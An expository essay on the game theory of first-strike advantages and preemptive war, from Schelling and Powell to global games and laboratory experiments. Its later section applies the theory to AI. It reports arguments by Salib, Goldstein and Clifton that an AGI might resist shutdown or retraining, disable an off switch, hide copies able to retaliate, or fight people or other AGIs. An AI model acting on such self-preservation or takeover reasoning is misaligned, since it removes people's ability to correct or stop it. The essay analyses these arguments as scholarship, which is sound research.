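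A first-strike advantage can also stop states from sharing the information they would need to find a deal, because the advantage may depend on keeping that information secret. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its leaders were willing to compromise if Russia would too, but Russia underrated their forces. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of those forces, and revealing its war plan would have made Japan less likely to win. A government that has found a flaw in its rival's military software faces a similar problem, because the rival can repair the flaw once it knows about it.

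### One mechanism for preemption and prevention

Powell objected to the habit of explaining war mainly by what governments don't know. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims during the 1930s. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became more confident that satisfying Hitler would take more than it was willing to concede, and this knowledge made war more likely because it made Britain readier to fight. Powell granted that Hitler might not have invaded Poland that year if he had known that Britain would fight, but thought Hitler was prepared to fight Britain eventually.

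Powell examined how war could start without any uncertainty. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits over time, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can fight to secure an expected share for good, but fighting destroys some of the benefits. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to persuade its rival not to attack in the meantime. It can offer generous terms today, but the rival knows it will demand more once it is strong. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two would save by avoiding war.

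Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and war would destroy a tenth of the benefits. If B fights now, it wins with probability 0.6 and can expect 0.54 of the benefits in every period. If it waits, A could get 0.63 by fighting and will accept nothing less, so B can keep at most 0.37. A could let B have everything in the first period, but it can't credibly promise more than 0.37 after that. B will attack if it values the next period at more than about 73 per cent of the present one. This preventive war happens even though both states agree about everything, including how strong each of them is and will be.

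Powell's insight was that a first-strike advantage produces the same kind of shift. When a state decides to go on talking, it gives its rival the opportunity to strike first. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks and 0.4 if it lets B attack, so by holding back it effectively moves from a strong position to a weak one. For states that care enough about the future, the condition for war is the same in both cases. With s as the size of the shift and d as the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy, peace breaks down if

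s(1 − d) > d

For preventive war, s is the rise in the rival's chance of winning, and for preemptive war it is p_f − p_s. In either case, if s is 0.3, peace breaks down when war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the benefits. This limit differs a little from Fearon's because war here destroys part of the benefits themselves, which also reduces the gain from a successful surprise attack.

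Leventoğlu and Slantchev replied that a large shift is not enough to cause war, and that Powell's mechanism does not explain how a war could end before one side is destroyed. They modelled war as a series of destructive battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. In their model, a believable threat to fight on for a long time would deter a surprise attack. But after a battle, both states would rather settle than carry out that threat. Each knows this in advance, so their preference for peace makes a surprise attack more tempting. Fighting eventually makes a settlement possible by using up the resources that another surprise attack could win. By then, both states may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start. In this model, the danger of a first strike depends on what the victim would be willing to do afterwards as well as on what it would have left.

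Powell also described a reason for war that involves no shift in power. If two states must spend heavily on arms forever to deter each other, one of them may prefer to fight once to end the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might in time drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

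### What is left of the distinction

The shared condition leaves out how quickly the shift happens and which side it favours. If a rival grows gradually, the two states may be able to avoid war by adjusting their terms step by step. A state that passes up a first strike is vulnerable immediately, with no time to negotiate. Both states also face this danger at once, whereas a rival's growth gives only the declining state a preventive motive, and the rising state would rather wait.

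Fearon argued that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

Warning helps against preemption only in some cases. If both states prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, good evidence that no attack is coming can calm them. But if the deal is unstable, each state learns from the same evidence that its rival is off guard. Warning can then keep the peace only by giving the victim time to prepare, which raises p_s and narrows the gap.

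First-strike advantages and shifts in power also require different remedies. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits and the first-strike gap is 0.3, which is enough for war. If the states hide or protect their forces, halving the gap to 0.15, peace becomes stable. The same measure would not help against a rival whose chance of winning was about to rise by 0.3. Preventing war in that case would require a slower rise or a way to make the rival's promises binding. An outside power that could enforce agreements would help in both cases, but Baliga and Sjöström note that where striking first gives an advantage, war may be unavoidable if a state can launch a surprise attack before anyone has signed the treaty.

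The two dangers can also add up. If a state can strike first now, and waiting would both give its rival that opportunity and make the rival stronger, s in Powell's condition is the sum of the two shifts. When war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits, neither a first-strike gap of 0.15 nor a rise of 0.15 in the rival's strength is enough for war on its own, but the two together are. The race to superintelligence described in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* might produce both. A government that feared its rival's future power might then attack even if the first-strike advantage alone would have been too small to lead it to do so.

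## How small doubts can destroy a peace both sides prefer

Schelling assumed that two countries that both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack would choose peace, as long as the known risk of an irrational attack was low enough. Later theorists dropped this assumption and asked how much doubt about the other side's choice it would take to destroy such a peace.

In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each country, a lone attacker gets h, its victim gets −h, and both get 0 if both attack. If q is North's estimate of the chance that South attacks, North should attack once q is above 1 − h. This is Schelling's limit, and it applies when North fears a deliberate attack as well as a mistaken one.

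### The safer choice

Game theorists call a choice risk dominant if it is safer when a player has no idea what the other will do. In *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Yildiz defines it for symmetric games as the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. With q at 0.5, attack is the safer choice if h is above 0.5. At h = 0.6, for example, holding back is worth 0.2 against such an opponent and attacking is worth 0.3. Both countries would still much prefer peace, which is worth 1.

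As with Schelling's limit, the threshold falls if the victim loses more than the attacker gains. If the victim loses L, attacking is the safer choice whenever h + L is more than 1.

Risk dominance doesn't determine what two rational countries will do. If h is 0.6 and this is common knowledge, peace is still an equilibrium. Neither country has an obvious reason to assume the other is as likely to attack as not, but a theorem from 1993 provides one.

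### When each side has its own estimate

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games in which payoffs are drawn at random from a range and each player observes them with its own small error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, ruling out bad choices step by step is enough to lead both players to the risk-dominant choice.

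Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000) works through an example with two investors. An investor gains θ by investing if the other also invests, θ − 1 by investing if the other doesn't, and nothing by staying out. For Schelling's countries, attacking rather than holding back gains h if the other country attacks and h − 1 if it doesn't, so the investment result applies with h in place of θ.

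Suppose that each country's estimate of h has a standard error of 0.1, and that each considered every value equally likely beforehand. A country that estimates h at more than 1 attacks whatever it expects the other to do. If its estimate is 0.95, the other may well have an estimate above 1, and at that level even a small chance of being attacked is enough to make it attack too. Every country with an estimate above about 0.85 should therefore attack. Once both know that, the threshold falls to about 0.75, then to 0.69, and keeps falling towards 0.5. The same reasoning applies from the other end. Holding back is always best when h is below 0, and the threshold below which countries should hold back rises from there towards 0.5.

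It ends there because a country whose estimate lies exactly on the threshold considers the other's estimate equally likely to be higher or lower. It therefore considers the other equally likely to attack or hold back, which is the case that risk dominance describes.

With smaller errors, the chain of reasoning takes more steps but reaches the same result. If North estimates h at 0.60 and no estimate can be wrong by more than 0.01, North knows that South's estimate is at most 0.62. But if South's estimate were 0.62, South couldn't rule out that North's was 0.64. Each round of reasoning about what the other side believes adds another 0.02, and after 20 rounds the chain reaches an estimate of 1. Both countries know that h is well below 1, but the lack of common knowledge of this is enough to destroy the peace.

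Few leaders would reason through 20 such rounds. Morris and Shin point out that they don't need to, because a player who treats the other's choice as a coin toss will reach the same decision. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way.

The theorem applies only if h could be high enough that attacking is always best, or low enough that holding back is always best. The second condition requires that a surprise attack could leave the attacker worse off than its victim. If everyone knew that h was above 0, war would remain an equilibrium even at low values of h, with each side attacking because it expects the other to.

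The countries' private estimates must also be precise enough relative to the public evidence. Suppose the public evidence puts h at 0.6 and each government's private estimate has a standard error of 0.01. By Yildiz's formulas for normally distributed errors, there is again an equilibrium in which both almost always keep the peace if the public evidence has a standard error below about 0.04, four times that of each private estimate.

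This dependence on relative precision is also a weakness. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2007) lists it among recent criticisms of the theory, along with the worry that nobody knows what the "noisy" signals correspond to in real life. It would be hard to say how precise a government's private estimate of a first-strike advantage is, let alone how that precision compares with that of the public evidence.

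### Three ranges of first-strike advantage

With Schelling's payoffs, the value of surprise falls into three ranges.

| Value of h | If h is common knowledge | If each side has a slightly different private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Peace and war are both equilibria | Peace survives |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Peace and war are both equilibria | Both attack |
| Above 1 | Both attack | Both attack |

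Between 0.5 and 1, two countries can go to war even though they have the same preferences and nearly the same information as a pair that stays at peace. The two pairs differ only in what each country knows about the other's knowledge. Above 1, more knowledge can't help, because the countries are in the same position as Fearon's two states when no division is stable.

The ranges describe small doubts about the size of h. Doubts about the other government's character can work differently.

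### How a few hostile governments frighten the rest

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two governments that each decide whether to build a new weapon. A government suffers a large loss, d, if only its rival builds, and gains a small advantage, μ, if it builds alone. Building costs c, which includes political and moral costs, and each government knows only its own c. A government whose c is below μ builds regardless of what its rival does. Any other government would rather that neither built.

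An invented example shows how fear spreads. Let d be 10 and μ be 0.4, and let the cost of building, c, be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Five per cent of governments have a cost below 0.4 and always build. The others know this, and a 5 per cent risk of falling behind makes any government with a cost below 0.88 build too. That raises the share to 11 per cent, which frightens governments with slightly higher costs into building. The share rises to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone. Both governments build even if both have high costs and would much rather not. If fewer governments were hostile enough to always build, the process would take more steps but end the same way.

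The spread of fear depends on a "multiplier condition", which requires that for every cost c, the share of governments with a lower cost, multiplied by d, is at least c. There must be enough governments at each level of reluctance to frighten those slightly more reluctant. If 5 per cent were hostile and all the rest had costs above 6, only the hostile 5 per cent would build, because the risk would be too small for anyone else to build against. For fear to spread, the chance of meeting a hostile rival can be tiny, but governments must be widely uncertain about how reluctant the others are.

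Two governments that each have a cost of 7 will build, even though each would do better to hold back if its opponent were equally likely to build or hold back. They build because each must allow for the possibility that its rival is less reluctant, so risk dominance doesn't explain the result. Doubts about a rival's motives can therefore destroy a peace that could survive small errors about the value of surprise.

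Baliga and Sjöström suggested that their model could also describe a decision to attack, but cautioned that if governments see a large first-strike advantage, most of them may want to attack even a peaceful rival. Mistaken fear is then no longer the problem. In their 2024 survey, they build a version with an explicit first-strike advantage and find the same cascade. In *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), they add that fear of attack makes a country more aggressive only if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise each side has more reason to back down when it expects the other to be tough.

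### When talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk between rival governments works because they differ in how much they care about matching the other's choice. Without that difference, every government might make the same promise not to build and nobody would believe it, since each wants its rival to hold back and can make or break a promise without penalty.

In this equilibrium, very tough governments send a friendly message and build anyway. The governments most reluctant to build also send a friendly message, and mean it. Those in between want above all to match what the rival does, and they send a tough message. If both messages are tough, neither side builds, since each has learned that the other isn't one of the very tough governments. If one is tough and the other friendly, both build. If both are friendly, the reluctant governments hold back and take the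 risk that the other was lying.

Governments between the hostile few and the reluctant majority send tough messages, which separates them from the governments that send friendly ones. Without this separation, fear would spread through these middle governments from the few to the majority. If hostile governments are rare enough, the separation reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

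The result has limits. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk does not solve the problem if the first-strike advantage is large or if the danger comes from a faulty warning system. They also describe talks that ended badly. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, and Germany took a hawkish stance. In 1935 Germany accepted a limit of 35 per cent of the British fleet, and Hitler later broke the agreement. Such deceptions are possible in the model because very tough governments always send the friendly message.

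If a country must mobilise before it can attack, a visible decision not to mobilise is more convincing than a message. In their survey, Baliga and Sjöström show that the most reluctant governments will risk not mobilising if hostile ones are rare enough. But if both sides mobilise, each takes the other's preparations as a bad sign and both attack.

### Why more weapons can make peace less secure

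*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, working paper 2008, published 2010) applies the theory of small private errors to armed conflict. In its model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack, until one of them does. The paper distinguishes a "predatory" motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, from a "preemptive" motive, the gain from attacking rather than being caught off guard when the rival also attacks.

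Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the payoff of a surprise attacker, S that of its victim, and W the payoff of each group when both attack. If everything is common knowledge, peace is possible as long as F is no greater than V. What the victim would suffer doesn't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to be one. When each side has a slightly different estimate of the value of peace, equally armed groups can keep the peace only if

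F + W − S < V

With Schelling's payoffs this becomes 2h < 1, which again gives a limit of 0.5.

More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone. They lower F, so under common knowledge they always help keep the peace. But they may lower S by even more, which increases the fear of a surprise attack. The invented payoffs below, with V equal to 1, show how the effect can change direction as weapons become more destructive.

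| Weapons on both sides | Surprise attacker (F) | Both attack (W) | Victim (S) | F + W − S | Result with private errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | Peace possible |
| Heavier | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 1.1 | Both attack |
| Devastating to everyone | −5.0 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.9 | Peace possible |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this as a possible explanation of why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles are widely thought to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They didn't test it against data on wars. The last row assumes that the attacker suffers nearly as much as the victim. If one side could destroy the other's nuclear forces before they were used, the payoffs would be closer to those in the middle row, however destructive the weapons were.

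Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. Under common knowledge, it only makes the stronger side more tempted to attack. With private errors, it can reduce both sides' fear, because the stronger side has little to lose from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain by attacking first. Peace between unequal groups requires the product of their (V − F) values to exceed the product of their (W − S) values. Suppose F is 0.5 and W − S is 0.6 for both. The products are 0.25 and 0.36, so the groups fight. If F is 0.8 for the stronger and 0.1 for the weaker, and W − S is 0.1 for both, the products are 0.18 and 0.01, so peace is possible. The weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to make an unprovoked attack unattractive.

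A similar argument applies to outside intervention that arrives late. Under common knowledge, a promise to intervene makes war more likely, because intervention would shorten the suffering that deters an attacker. When each side's information contains private errors, the same promise may prevent war by limiting how much the victim of a surprise attack can lose. This effect is most likely where the victim would otherwise keep falling further behind.

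### What Schelling assumed to be known

Chassang and Padro i Miquel write that the two players' fears of surprise attack "compound", whereas Schelling found that known risks do not. The results are compatible because Schelling assumed that each country's risk of irrational attack and all the payoffs were common knowledge, so South could work out whether its own risk was enough to frighten North into attacking.

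In the later models, neither side can be sure how much risk the other will tolerate. South, for example, doesn't know exactly how much North values a surprise attack or how reluctant North is to make one. South might be facing a version of North that would attack at a level of risk other versions would tolerate, and it has to count that possibility as an additional danger. North must then allow for South's response, and so on.

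Baliga and Sjöström derive every later suspicion from a single distribution of possible governments, which Schelling's abandoned first attempt lacked. They credit him with the first clear statement of the spiral, and their model shows that his original intuition was sound under an assumption that his own formal model left out.

### What AI rivals would need to know together

Suppose two governments fear that AI has made surprise attack more valuable. Each secretly tests its own systems and its rival's, and each concludes that h is about 0.6. Better secret tests would make each government more certain of h, but not of what the other believes. In the models with private errors, they could still attack each other even if their estimates were almost perfect. Even a less accurate test could make peace possible if both governments watched it, because each would know what the other had seen.

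Shared evidence makes a peaceful equilibrium possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the governments will choose it. Morris and Shin note that people learn more from a public announcement than its content, because each listener also learns that the others have heard it. This applies to bad news too, so a public demonstration that AI could disable a country's warning network might alarm both governments at once.

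One government may be able to do a good deal alone to keep fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström found that fear can't spread in their model if either side's preferences are common knowledge. In the example above, a government whose cost was publicly known to be more than 0.88 could safely hold back, and so could any rival that wasn't hostile. That covers 89 per cent of governments. But a government would find it hard to prove its cost, since a hostile one would claim the same.

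A government is unlikely to disclose a software flaw that it hopes to exploit. It may be more willing to publish evidence that its own forces could survive an attack and retaliate, if it can do so without revealing where those forces are. Such evidence would give its rival less to gain from a surprise attack.

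## Mutual fear between people and AI systems, and among AI systems

The parties discussed so far have been governments or other groups of people. A few writers have applied the same theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities that can plan and act on its own. The theory applies even if an AGI feels no fear, as long as it predicts that people may switch it off and has a goal that it can't achieve once they do.

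### Shutdown and resistance

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a company that owns a misaligned AGI, one whose goals differ from the company's. The law lets the company delete or retrain the system, and the company has a commercial reason to do so, because an AGI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The AGI therefore has a reason to resist, and it can expect the police and the government to take the company's side. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, because a partial attack would leave the opponent able to hit back.

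Here, an "attack" by people includes shutdown and retraining, so routinely replacing old software would count. The AGI must also be in a middle range of power, because people could easily control a much weaker system and a much stronger one would have little to fear from them.

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

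These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. On Schelling's scale, a successful surprise attack is worth 2, so each side would attack even a rival it knew was peaceful. Conflict in this model therefore doesn't depend on fear, and better information about the other side's intentions wouldn't prevent it.

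The result depends on how much a one-sided attack destroys. Peace is worth 6,000 in total, and the attacker destroys 1,000 of that and keeps the other 5,000. If the attack destroyed 3,500, the attacker would keep 2,500, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace. The two sides would then be in a game of assurance, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept that the relation could be modelled this way, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest case to resolve. They also say they assume a balance favouring offence, but they describe a first-strike advantage.

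*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more hopeful view. It argues, partly from examples in nature, that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. The comparison with nature is weak if a first strike could eliminate a rival for good, because the species alive today are the ones that no rival has wiped out.

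### Which causes of war need a first-strike advantage

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's bargaining theory to relations between people and AI systems and identifies three causes of war. Most of the argument would hold even if neither side gained anything by striking first.

One cause of war is disagreement about who would win. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war to learn from, and people and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Regardless of who attacks first, each side then expects fighting to yield 56 per cent of the original stakes, and no division can give both that much.

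Another cause is the growth of AI's power, which may come in sudden jumps. People may attack while they can still win, and this preventive motive does not depend on a first-strike advantage either. Goldstein adds that the AI may foresee the attack and strike first. The AI's motive does depend on a first-strike advantage, because a rising power gains by waiting. If it could absorb an attack and fight just as well afterwards, it would have no reason to start the war.

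An off switch would give an AI a reason to strike first. In Goldstein's account, the two sides would find it hard to bargain over the switch, because accepting it would make the AI weaker. Using the switch is also a disarming strike, since the AI can't respond if people use it in time. An AI that expects them to use it therefore has a reason to disable it beforehand. Hidden copies that could retaliate would give the AI a second-strike capability and, by Schelling's reasoning, less cause to attack early. But people would then have lost their means of stopping the AI, and few would accept that in exchange for stability.

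The last cause concerns how far a war spreads. Enemies often limit their wars at obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, but an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3 and its opponent gets 0, so the advantage in a war already under way goes to whoever escalates first. This is an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back. If a side thinks its opponent is equally likely to escalate or hold back, both choices are worth 0.2 to it, and slightly more suspicion would make escalation the better choice.

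Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that people and AI systems would have a border to respect. Limiting growth would weaken the preventive motive. None of these proposals is designed to help either side survive a surprise attack.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs some of the rights that companies have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They first consider a simple right not to be deleted, and find it too fragile. Suppose this right moves 1,500 of the payoff from people to an AI that submits to them. The AI then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people would have to keep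 more than 3,000. People could also repeal the right later, and the AI would know this.

Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. A court could enforce a small deal, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, but not a promise not to attack. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

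Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after AIs are granted the rights. The rights turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is Schelling's original problem. The more future trade is worth, the more a side must fear attack before attacking becomes its better choice. If future trade is worth 5,100, a 10 per cent chance that the other side will attack is enough. If it is worth 10,000, the chance must exceed 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would also reassure an AI by showing that people understand the gains from trade and intend to cooperate.

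In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. The studies examined relations between states, whose relative power seldom changes as fast as an AI's might.

### An AI with a growing lead

The bargain gives an AI a reason for peace only while it has something to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last long after AI becomes better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because her half-hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to seize the energy and let them die.

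Salib and Goldstein concede that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, and they would deny AGIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely. But the danger of attack could arise well before an AI became that powerful. Their peaceful equilibrium requires that nobody know when trade will end. If both sides could see that the AI would have no use for people after a certain date, people would expect an attack by then and would have a reason to strike earlier. The AI could foresee this too. Salib and Goldstein describe a related danger, that people will attack a rising AI while they still can. They call this motive "preemptive", though it is preventive. They believe the gains from trade would overcome it, but that is possible only if people expect those gains to continue.

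The model also leaves out discounting, which lowers the value of gains that are distant or may never arrive. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were required, but this is true only if the discount is very small. In their example, if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, compared with 5,000 for attacking. The discount has to stay below 0.06 per cent per trade for trading to be worth more. Real trades could be much larger or more frequent, so the exact figure means little, but a modest yearly chance that the relationship will end could still outweigh a great deal of trade. The model also keeps the gain from attacking fixed, although trade would make both sides richer and leave more to seize.

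Rights might also help an AI buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They also reply that, in their model, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain without rights, so rights can't make it more likely. This reply depends on their assumption that humans and the AI start in a prisoner's dilemma. If the two are already in an assurance game, peace is possible without rights, and an AI made stronger by rights could be a greater threat.

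### When AI systems might fight each other

If several developers build AGI at about the same time, their systems may also come into conflict with one another. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays, consider how to prevent this. One of the essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, sets out the conditions under which rational agents would end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative. Apart from a few unlikely cases, at least one of these must hold:

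- The agents have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and can't or won't disclose it.
- They can't commit themselves to a peaceful settlement.
- They fail to coordinate, for instance because each commits itself to demands that the other has already ruled out.

A first-strike advantage large enough to make every deal unstable falls under the second condition. Some agents might also not regard conflict as bad for them. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as gains. Clifton warns that training could produce such agents if it rewards them for outperforming their opponents, since harming a rival improves an agent's relative score.

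AGIs might be much better than states at dealing with the first two conditions, because they could let rivals inspect copies of them or jointly build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why they might not be. Building a more transparent system may take so long that its owner falls behind. Early AGIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they are able to inspect each other. Some systems may be too complex for anyone to verify.

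The ability to make firmer commitments doesn't solve the third problem and may make it worse. Suppose two AGIs are dividing 100 units, and each commits to fight unless it gets 60, because it expects the other to settle for 40. Both then have to fight, and the firmer their commitments, the harder it is to stop. Clifton suggests fallback commitments, under which two agents with incompatible demands would move to another round of bargaining.

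### Promises written in code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how agents that can read each other's code could make binding promises. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

Two AI systems with the payoffs in the table above could each submit a program with the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise, attack". Both would then hold back, and each would get 3,000. If one system submitted a different program, the other would attack, and the system that submitted the different program would get at most 1,000. Peace is now an equilibrium, although the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side can change its program after seeing the other's.

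This rule is fragile because two programs that would behave the same way will attack each other if they differ by a single comma. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. In a more general result that Clifton cites, Kalai and colleagues (2010) showed that agents that can make conditional commitments and draw lots together can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone (1,000 in this example).

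In practice, each system would need to know that the code it has read is the code its rival will run, and that the rival has no other copy free to attack. It would also have to predict the rival's behaviour from that code, which is especially hard with today's neural networks. Their behaviour depends on vast numbers of parameters set in training, and Goldstein notes that they may act unpredictably in situations unlike those their developers tested. Another system could read every parameter and still not know whether the network would keep a promise in a crisis.

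Tennenholtz's simplest program avoids part of this difficulty, because comparing two files requires no understanding of either. But two identical neural networks may act differently if they receive different instructions. Developers could instead have an ordinary, readable program control a neural network's access to weapons or computer networks. The commitment would cover only actions that had to pass through that program, and an AI system skilled at finding software flaws might get around it.

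Inspection can be dangerous, because a rival that examines a network to see whether it is peaceful may also learn how to disable it. Clifton proposes that each agent make a copy of itself, and that the copies inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a deal. Somebody would have to make sure that the copies reported nothing else. Both agents would also have to refrain from attacking during the inspection, which is hardest when striking first brings a large advantage.

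Program equilibrium helps less between people and AI, because people have no source code to show. An AI judging whether people will keep a promise has to rely on their laws and past conduct, and a later government can change the laws.

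## What people and language models do in first-strike games

In a real crisis it is hard to tell whether a government attacked out of fear, because it usually had other reasons. A laboratory game can remove those reasons by making an attack cost the attacker money and bring nothing but safety.

### Paying to disarm a stranger

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a two-player game of this kind. Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the experiment, gives the payoffs. Each player can press a red button, and if neither does, both get 1,500 points. A player who presses it loses 100 points, but the opponent loses 1,000 and can no longer press their own button. The attacker therefore ends up with 1,400 points and the victim with 500.

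Nobody gains by attacking a peaceful opponent in this game. Simunovic and colleagues found that the mere possibility of an attack still led a significant proportion of participants to strike first. According to Hey Sigmund, most players struck first when they thought their opponent could attack.

Even a small fear of attack can make pressing the button worthwhile. A player who is sure of pressing first does better on average by attacking once the chance of being attacked passes 10 per cent. If each player is equally likely to be first when both try to attack, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same research, calls staying passive the choice that earns a player most. That is true only if the opponent will probably stay passive too. Against an opponent who is as likely to attack as not, staying passive earns an average of 1,000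 points and attacking earns 1,175, even if each player is equally likely to press first. If most participants did attack, those who feared an attack were right about their opponents.

Some people might also press the button out of spite, since it hurts the opponent ten times as much as it costs the attacker. A player has no reason to fear an opponent who can't attack, so attacking one would suggest spite. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested both motives with 176 participants and found that fear led people to attack and spite did not. In both experiments, it made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group, but the experimenters had created these groups on trivial grounds. Hatred between real nations could have a larger effect.

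In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't hit back, so each player has more to lose as the game goes on. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear starts to spread only if a few governments are hostile, but these players feared a kind of opponent that the experiment didn't find. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

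Governments decide in groups, which may behave differently from individuals. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) adapted the button game to conflict between groups. In the first experiment, a possible threat made people feel intense fear and hope but didn't change how often they attacked. Two further experiments made the groups more realistic, one by adding punishment and the other by adding leadership. In both, people who faced a threat tended to attack preemptively.

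Experiments like these often use students who play for small sums, so their attack rates can't be used to estimate how often a cabinet would launch missiles. They do show that people will attack without greed or hatred, a part of Schelling's argument that can rarely be isolated in historical cases. The results also depend on how much a player loses by attacking mistakenly, which in the button game is a fifteenth of what the player has. If players lost 800 points for pressing the button instead of 100, a player who was sure of pressing first should hold back until the risk of attack reached 80 per cent. A nuclear first strike would usually be closer to the 800-point version, unless the attacker expected to escape retaliation.

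Studying preventive war requires a different game. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising power made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power could accept it or fight. Between the stages, the rising power became more likely to win a war. There were fewer wars when this shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself, as Powell's theory predicts. Communication also reduced the number of wars, which is harder to explain with Powell's theory, though some players may have believed promises that nobody could enforce.

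### A way into the enemy's command network

In 1987 Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, warned that the people running the superpowers' command systems might come to fear the systems' vulnerability so much that they would seriously consider striking first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this idea in a war game about cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces.

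The game had 580 players in 115 teams, and more than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience. About one in six was an expert on nuclear weapons, and a similar share were experts on cyber operations. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering a preemptive nuclear attack. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions.

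Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams secret access to the enemy's command network. They told some teams that the enemy had the same kind of access to theirs. In either case, an attack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had been told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the enemy's command network, first scenario | Attacked the enemy's command network, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
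|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had access, and so did the enemy | 38% | About half the rate below | 92% | 11% |
| Only it had access | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Only the enemy had access | 28% | No access given | No access given | 0% |
| Neither had access | 28% | No access given | No access given | 0% |

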